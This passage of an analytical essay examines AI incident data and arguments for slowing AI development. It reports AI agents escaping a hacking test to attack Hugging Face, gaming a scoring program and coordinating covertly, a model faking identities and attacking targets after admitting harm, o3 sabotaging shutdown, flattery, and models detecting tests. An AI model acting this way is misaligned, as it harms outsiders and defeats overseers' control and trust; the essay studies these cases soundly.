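De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to make a harder judgement about why incidents happened. GPT-5 classified 286 of the 1,256 incidents in the database as having occurred at work, and 214 of those involved a task on the researchers' list, such as drafting legal documents. The team asked 202 workers which traits they would want in an AI system doing each task, using 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative and practical. GPT-5 then read the news reports and judged whether the system had shown the trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

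The researchers classed 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%, as caused by "misaligned" AI, by which they meant only that the AI did not match the surveyed workers' preferences. When a South African legal team's research tool invented court cases, the researchers recorded it as too imaginative for lawyers who wanted it to be practical. Most people would say the tool was wrong. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the affected tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise". Hardly any incidents involved the reverse, as one would expect if "precise" mostly means "works properly".

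The study also has no comparison group. With 12 pairs of traits to choose from, GPT-5 might find a mismatch in many systems that never caused an incident. Unless somebody checks those systems too, we can't tell from the 83.6% figure whether mismatches make incidents more likely.

Two researchers checked GPT-5's answers on 100 incidents at each of three stages. Agreement was too low at the first two, so they rewrote the instructions and tested them on the same 100 incidents. Agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.85 at one stage and from 0.76 to 0.97 at the other. New incidents would have been a fairer test, since the rewrite was meant to correct errors in the old instructions. At the second and third stages, the researchers also saw GPT-5's answers before deciding whether they agreed, which tends to raise agreement.

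The claim that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatches is weaker still. It comes from a survey of 197 American developers who had not necessarily worked on any of the systems involved. When those surveyed preferred the trait that workers disliked, the study attributed the mismatch to the real system's developers. The paper also attributes 293 of 378 cases to developers, which is 77.5%, not 74%. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about what workers want from such tools, but not of figures for what causes incidents.

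### The missing denominator

A count of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks × failure rate × chance that someone reports a failure

Only the reports are public. In an example with invented numbers, reports rise fivefold while people give agents ten times as many tasks.

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Reported failures | 65 | 325 | × 5 |
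| Reported failures per million tasks | 65 | 32.5 | × 0.5 |

If reports of failures rise fivefold while the number of tasks rises tenfold, the reported rate per task halves. If tasks only double, the rate rises two and a half times. A change in people's willingness to post about failures would also alter the rate. The X study acknowledges that it lacks this information and that wider use could explain the increase. Reports would probably have risen whether models were getting worse or just being used more, so the increase is only weak evidence that models are getting worse.

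The total number of failures still matters for some purposes. If agents become twice as reliable but people use them ten times as much, five times as many users will lose files. A government deciding how much help those users need should look at the total. Someone asking whether training methods are improving needs the rate.

In a test, the researchers know how many times the system had a chance to fail. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on the same 904 scenarios, and the pass rates ranged from 43% to 90%. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown.

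The total number of runs is also known for AISI's security tests, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Even if the runs had been identical and independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 14%. But the runs differed, and Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unauthorised actions, so a different mix of models would have given a different figure. Above all, these were hacking exercises with some safeguards off, which differ greatly from everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and there is no known way to convert the 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use.

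Companies could get a more reliable count by searching their own records, as Anthropic did after its security incidents. The size of that search is known, but it covers only one company and only the worst kind of event. Searching customers' sessions for deleted files or false reports of success would be more useful to ordinary users.

### What gets posted and what stays hidden

People post what surprises them. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. The story probably spread because it is funny. Some collections openly select for attention. Turtayev and colleagues included "viral potential" in their criteria when they invited the public to submit examples of agents misbehaving. They received 295 entries and gave prizes to nine. Contributors could revise a scenario until the agent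 failed, so the collection shows what can go wrong under pressure but not how often it does.

Other harms rarely reach any collection. Software developers, who can read an agent's logs and recognise a mistake, posted most of the Observatory's cases this year. A patient or a job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Researchers found the health-cost program's problem in hospital records, and the patients it passed over did not report it. Confidentiality rules may also prevent employees from sharing a transcript. Successful deception is the most obvious gap, since users can report only the lies they notice.

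Slow harms are missing for a similar reason. A system that made a thousand decisions slightly worse would produce no entry. In the workplace study, only 0.4% of the affected tasks involved a system that was too polite, but De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn against finding this reassuring, because flattery takes time to do damage and seldom makes the news.

The X study concludes that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than its count. This is very likely right, since many users never post. But a collection that misses most real failures can still contain many doubtful reports.

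### Duties to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The X study calls this too slow for an emergency, when officials might need information within hours or minutes. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents.

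California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent erasing a family's photographs would not count.

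The United States has no general federal equivalent, and its main federal reporting requirement covers vehicles. In 2021 NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but the order doesn't cover a driverless taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Even complete reports under all of these rules would give regulators only the number of failures. To work out how common failures are, regulators would also need the total number of tasks performed or miles driven.

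## Do these failures justify caution about more capable AI?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons to slow AI development. Others attributed the attack to careless engineering. Caution can mean anything from better testing to a complete halt, and an argument that justifies better testing may not justify a halt. People have drawn at least five arguments for caution from the failures, and they often fail to distinguish them.

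| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Companies with skilled staff and plenty of money have released systems that did what the companies did not want. Similar companies will build more capable systems with similar methods. | Nobody should assume that a new system will behave as its developer intends. |
| Specification | Designers have failed to turn simple aims, such as showing people posts they value, into something software can optimise. Larger aims are harder. | Designers will probably get larger aims wrong too. |
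| Extrapolation | Present faults do limited damage because present systems can do only so much. Capability is growing faster than developers are removing faults. | The same faults will do far more damage later. |
| Competition | Companies have released products early, despite warnings, because they feared rivals. Rivalry will be at least as strong when products are more dangerous. | Companies will release dangerous systems too early unless something stops them. |
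| Warning shot | Small failures tend to come before large ones with the same cause. After a large one it may be too late to act. | People should act on the small ones. |

### Unwanted behaviour in released products

Evan Hubinger's collection of Bing transcripts was an early use of the existence argument. *AI #1*, a roundup of the same week's events, drew on his collection to make the broader claim that nobody understands what is inside language models and that attempts to control them "have a way of not working out".

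OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, supports the argument for caution better than the more famous Bing example. OpenAI published what it had wanted, what it had tested and how the flattery got past its checks, which Microsoft never did for Bing. The update is very strong evidence, but only for a modest claim about one company's checks at one time.

Critics can accept the argument and still see little cause for concern, because every industry sells faulty products. Carmakers recall cars, and nobody concludes that driving should stop. A single failure also doesn't show how often systems fail or how badly. The reply is that the argument only rules out presuming a system is safe because able, well-meaning engineers built it. A developer whose product could do great damage therefore needs other evidence of safety. That justifies testing and monitoring, but doesn't by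 itself justify building more slowly.

### Getting larger aims right

Stuart Russell is the best-known proponent of the specification argument, and social media feeds are one of his main examples. They are a weaker example than the health-cost program, because companies that wanted people to keep scrolling often got what they wanted. No hospital meant to pass over its sickest patients, yet the software predicted costs accurately and an ordinary check of its predictions found nothing wrong. This suggests that designers can't easily tell a good proxy from a bad one. But it is weak evidence that larger aims are harder to specify, because one narrow program could fail this way even if they weren't.

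Language models also let designers state an aim in ordinary words, and the model will usually understand it, including many exceptions that nobody wrote down. A modern chatbot told to help the sickest patients first would hardly need to be told how illness differs from cost. If machines understand what people mean, Russell's inference from clicks to larger aims is much weaker.

However, a model may understand an aim and still not act on it. In AISI's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, then attacked anyway when it had a task to finish. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that this behaviour comes from training. Early language models could answer single prompts but not carry out complex tasks, so companies added training on coding, hacking and games, which rewards success. According to the essay, this training gives models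 goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that led to success before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the first two levels well, since the agents were trying to trick a scoring program. Investigators have not shown that any agent sought greater abilities for their own sake. Even without that third level, the specification argument applies in a different form. Designers can state the aim, but they still train the system with a score that is only a proxy for it.

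### The same fault in a stronger system

Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents with a "similar level of misalignment" could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This extrapolation assumes that the fault stays the same as capability grows. AISI's hundred simulated exercises are the best available check on that assumption, and the results are mixed. Attempted attacks became more common from one OpenAI model to the next, but almost disappeared in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the OpenAI models, refrained from attacking mainly because it predicted that an attack would fail. This is close to what Amodei fears, which is a disposition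 that does no harm until the system can act on it.

The fall in faults at Anthropic would be unlikely if faults simply persisted as models improved, and the rise at OpenAI would be unlikely if developers reliably removed them. Both trends are hard to interpret, because several of the models suspected that the exercises were not real. Overall, the results are about as likely if faults will persist as if they won't, so they are weak evidence either way. The strongest single case for the extrapolation argument is Mythos 5's attempt to get harmful code into a real project, because AISI found that the model made more of the relevant reasoning errors than less capable models from the same company.

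### Hilton's analysis of Bing

In *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023), Benjamin Hilton gave a reason to expect that extrapolation from Bing would fail. The article was published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems. Hilton took AI risk seriously and thought there was a small chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, but he considered Bing poor evidence for it.

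Hilton gave a mundane explanation for Bing's threats. Microsoft was in a hurry to launch before Google, it may have communicated badly with OpenAI, and something had gone wrong in the training meant to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Perhaps the training data were too few or too poor. The training had partly worked, since Bing often refused to hold racist conversations and ended even its worst threats with smiley emojis. He compared the launch to that of Assassin's Creed Unity, a 2014 video game notorious for its bugs.

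Hilton was worried about a different kind of misalignment, which depends on instrumental convergence. This is the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both would help it reach the goal. The argument applies only to a system that has a coherent goal and makes plans to achieve it, and Hilton thought there were much better explanations of Bing's behaviour than a plan. In a footnote, he admitted he was unsure what it means to have a goal, and counted that vagueness against the whole instrumental convergence argument.

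He also doubted that Bing revealed much about how companies would treat dangerous systems. The chatbot could be cruel, but it gave people no harmful information they could not easily find online. His best guess was that companies have more incentive to be careful with more dangerous systems, so a sloppy launch of a fairly harmless product is weak evidence that the same company would be sloppy with a lethal one.

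This analysis was sound given the evidence available in 2023. Bing's insults were about as likely whether or not later systems would have dangerous goals, so they should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of that risk. Hilton did draw one worrying lesson, that companies racing each other may deploy systems before they are ready.

### Do his reasons hold for agents?

Agents that work on a task over many steps are a harder case for Hilton. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made plans, rebuilt their message board after losing it, and took control of servers to further other aims. Mythos 5 created fake identities because it needed a maintainer's approval. These systems had goals in the everyday sense and pursued instrumental goals, so a premise that was missing in 2023 now holds at least in part.

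But the goals seem to have lasted no longer than the task. Investigators have not reported an agent that tried to keep its power after an exercise ended. In the catastrophe Hilton describes, AI takes power permanently, so his objection still applies in a narrower form.

His guess about incentives has held up less well. OpenAI left its agents' reasoning unmonitored during a hacking test and failed for weeks to deal with problems its own staff had noticed. If companies reliably took more care as the danger grew, such lapses would be especially unlikely in a hacking test. OpenAI did pause training and add controls afterwards, so the incentive exists, but in this case the company acted only after the damage was done. Hilton was also thinking mainly about when companies choose to release a system, but these agents reached other people's computers before there was any release to postpone.

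He thought it unlikely that a company would accidentally build a system capable of large catastrophes. Nothing since has disproved that. But OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents had attacked another company, so a developer can be unaware of what its systems are doing, as well as what they could do.

The comparison with buggy software holds up best. Misconfigured networks and faulty prompts, which ordinary engineering can fix, contributed to most of the incidents. But such faults can't fully explain the behaviour of Mythos 5, which kept attacking in AISI's simulations after researchers had corrected its false beliefs.

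### Misalignment or poor security?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the Hugging Face attack has little to do with machine intentions. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls it a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility" and argues that very basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She adds that talk of autonomous machines is convenient for the company because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful.

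Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also sees the attack as more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He objects to a popular account in which the agents were "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves", and would prefer the dry style of an NTSB crash report. The same objection applies to Amodei's description of the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. Such language makes it hard to separate what the agents did from a story about why they did it.

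According to *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as it goes on, so Alabi thinks each new capability should prompt a fresh decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody anticipated. This explanation is less comforting than negligence, which better management could fix, because Perrow held that some complex systems will have accidents even when they are managed competently.

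Poor security explains how the agents got out, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they tried. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point by comparing AI safeguards with human ones. People behave well partly because they imitate those around them and partly because of their upbringing, and police and prisons are there for when both fail. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent of the police, but that doesn't explain why more than half of over a thousand agents joined an attack and none alerted a human.

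The 700 copies that joined the attack did not decide independently, because most of the agents ran on one model and read each other's messages. This makes the numbers less damning than they sound. Even so, the attack is more likely if training had left the model too willing to break rules for a good score than if the model was sound and only the network was faulty. The attack is therefore evidence of misalignment in the weak sense that the model favoured something its designers did not want.

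### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to the alarmed reading of these failures. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products. Each happens on its own timescale, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

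In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from July 2026, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions, so by "normal" he does not mean trivial. He disagrees with people who see capability charts rising and infer that the world will change within a year or two. He thinks many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a large effect, good or bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, an index of their essays, includes the related thesis that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

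If they are right, people who extrapolate are mistaking capability for damage, and society would have years to notice failures and adapt. The agent incidents fit this view poorly. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents acted directly on computers that were already connected to the internet, so the attack did not depend on anyone adopting anything first. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against that kind of harm, though better computer security might.

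In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two responses to the incidents. AI safety researchers mostly see an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security specialists see companies that skipped basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists about what happened at OpenAI, where known methods would have prevented the attack. But they reject the idea that 30-year-old security techniques are enough for AI agents, and they argue that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest in doing so.

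The two authors want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into control, usable tools based on that research, and organisational standards that ensure companies use the tools. They are cautiously optimistic that, with these measures, control can keep pace with capability. This is also a case for caution, though of a different kind from Amodei's. The two sides disagree less about the Hugging Face attack than about how much time remains to prepare for a worse one.

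A simpler reason for calm is that companies repair failures once the public notices them, as Microsoft did with Bing and xAI with Grok. The record is less encouraging where a failure is private, where the company benefits from it, or where the first fix falls short, as Waymo's did with school buses. A quick repair is also little evidence that the underlying fault was shallow, because a company will suppress the visible symptom either way. Some failures may also be impossible to repair in time, since a company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon but may have no way to withdraw a botnet that has copied itself across other people's machines.

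### Releasing early because of rivals

Bing remains the best case for the competition argument, because Microsoft launched it despite OpenAI's advice to go slowly. Both Hilton and *AI #1* blamed the race with Google for the chatbot's condition at launch. A hasty launch after a partner's warning is more likely if rivalry overrides caution, but this launch is only moderate evidence that it does, since the warning was vague and companies launch many products that someone had doubts about.

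Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard model from game theory, in which each party does best by acting selfishly even though both would be better off if they cooperated. The table uses invented numbers to show one company's payoff for each combination of choices. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
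| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one extra point whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A guaranteed penalty of 1.5 points for racing would reverse the choice. If the rival slowed down, racing would earn 2.5 points and slowing down 3; if the rival raced, racing would earn 0.5 and slowing down 1. Somebody has to be able to detect racing to penalise it, which is one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading company.

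Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in effect disputes these payoffs. As Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he argues that customers will not want agents that depart from their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. If unsafe products already cost companies enough in lost customers and liability, they have reason to be careful whatever their rivals do, and no agreement is needed.

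The delay is evidence against the competition argument, because we would expect fewer such delays if that argument were right. But Zuckerberg's incentives work best for harm that customers notice and courts can trace to a company. People in the sycophancy experiments preferred the flattering replies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers to lose. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants to keep liability and add regulation.

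In October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's progress had ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, since such efforts are doomed if one party doesn't comply. That is too strong, because although a company that refuses makes restraint harder for the others, a law binding all of them would not need its consent.

### What makes a failure a warning shot?

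OpenAI itself has called the July attack a warning shot, and Amodei wants every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it. The events before the attack best support this argument. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months and had already caused an outage. These smaller failures had the same cause as the attack, and OpenAI could have prevented it by acting on them.

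This order of events is more likely if serious failures usually follow warning signs than if they come without any. But it is only one case, and investigators reconstructed it after they knew the outcome. Nobody has published a count of similar early signs that led to nothing, and without one it is hard to know how often a small failure justifies an expensive response.

While discussing Bing, Gwern Branwen raised a more basic objection, that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event, not something they observe. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubted the risk beforehand can call it a minor bug with an easy fix. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to change their mind if something convinces them. Branwen inferred that no warning shot would settle the matter.

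Another participant in the discussion cited Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. It killed nobody but caused an enormous backlash, while deadlier nuclear accidents are now obscure. If public reaction is so weakly related to severity, we can't use it to judge which events were true warnings.

One reply to Branwen proposed a stricter definition, under which the event would have been lethal if the shot had not happened to miss. AISI's incident comes closer to this than the Hugging Face attack does, because only the choices of two outsiders kept Mythos 5's harmful code from doing lasting damage. People still have to judge what would have happened if those outsiders had chosen differently, so the stricter definition leaves some room for argument, though less than before.

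Events in 2026 suggest that Branwen was right about the logic but too pessimistic about the response. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Berkeley, Pariser (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as an apparent turning point. The leader of one AI lab said it had substantially increased their concern about losing control. The attack also reached the wider public, partly for reasons unrelated to its value as evidence. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that it came when people were already angry about data centres. Khlaaf drew a quite different lesson from the same facts.

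It would help if a company and its critics agreed before a test which results would justify caution. They might agree, for example, that if a model attacks outsiders it has learned are real in more than 1% of simulated runs, the company will withhold it until the rate falls. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but neither side could reinterpret the result afterwards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a related proposal from Amodei, under which a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance or be deployed without evidence of particular safety properties. This checkpoint would apply even if no failure had occurred, so it would not depend on agreement about what a failure meant.

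Somebody still has to measure capability and judge the evidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. thezvi asks who would audit companies' risk reports and decide whether they are good enough, and expects that a determined company could game them. A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. People cannot write criteria for failures they have not imagined, and few would have thought to forbid agents from using a store of software packages as a message board. Fixed criteria therefore address Branwen's argument only for foreseeable dangers, and people will have to argue about what other events mean after they happen.

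### The calls to slow down in 2026

The first organised appeal was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories include chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

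The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary. In the letter, quoted by Reece (2026), the signatories said society might need "the option to buy time". The letter opens with the possibility that companies are close to automating AI research, so its case does not rest on any particular failure, and someone who thinks the Hugging Face attack was pure negligence could still sign it.

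Amodei went further in September. Besides the attack, he cited the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

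He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, the year of Bing's threats. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared doing research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, Bing's behaviour did not justify slowing down, but the agents of 2026 do, partly because researchers can learn from them.

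OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, but President Trump did not. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third such rejection in three days, by Scribner's count (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Trump claimed the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but CBS News could not establish which rules he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

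His main argument was that whoever wins in AI wins, and that only China benefits from opposition to it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise warned that hurried regulation would lose the race, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*. This does not refute any of the five arguments' claims about how AI systems and companies behave. The claim is that falling behind China would be worse than the failures, and chatbot transcripts cannot settle that.

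Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies "begging" for regulation, which reminded him of a Trojan horse. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and leading companies can gain from rules that burden newcomers. That is a good reason to check Amodei's evidence, but much of the evidence on the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, which do not share Anthropic's interests. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was no more receptive than Trump and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

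On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed two later White House steps: a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and an accord that advocates evaluators across the industry. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the proposal's main elements, including independent audits with the power to block a model and a wait of 60 to 90 days intended to keep models from building their successors without human involvement. Anthropic also delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. Amodei stressed that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a small counterexample to the view that companies slow down only after being embarrassed.

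Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this promise so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 km/h, a figure he now revised to 85 km/h.

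In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as competition allowed. In September, Amodei had thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

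These failures don't help much in choosing between 14 days, two years and many years, because they are evidence that faults exist, not of how long faults take to fix. It would be more useful to know how long a developer needs to correct a known fault, such as Mythos 5's tendency to explain away signs that a target is real, and to confirm that the correction works when the model isn't treating the situation as a test.
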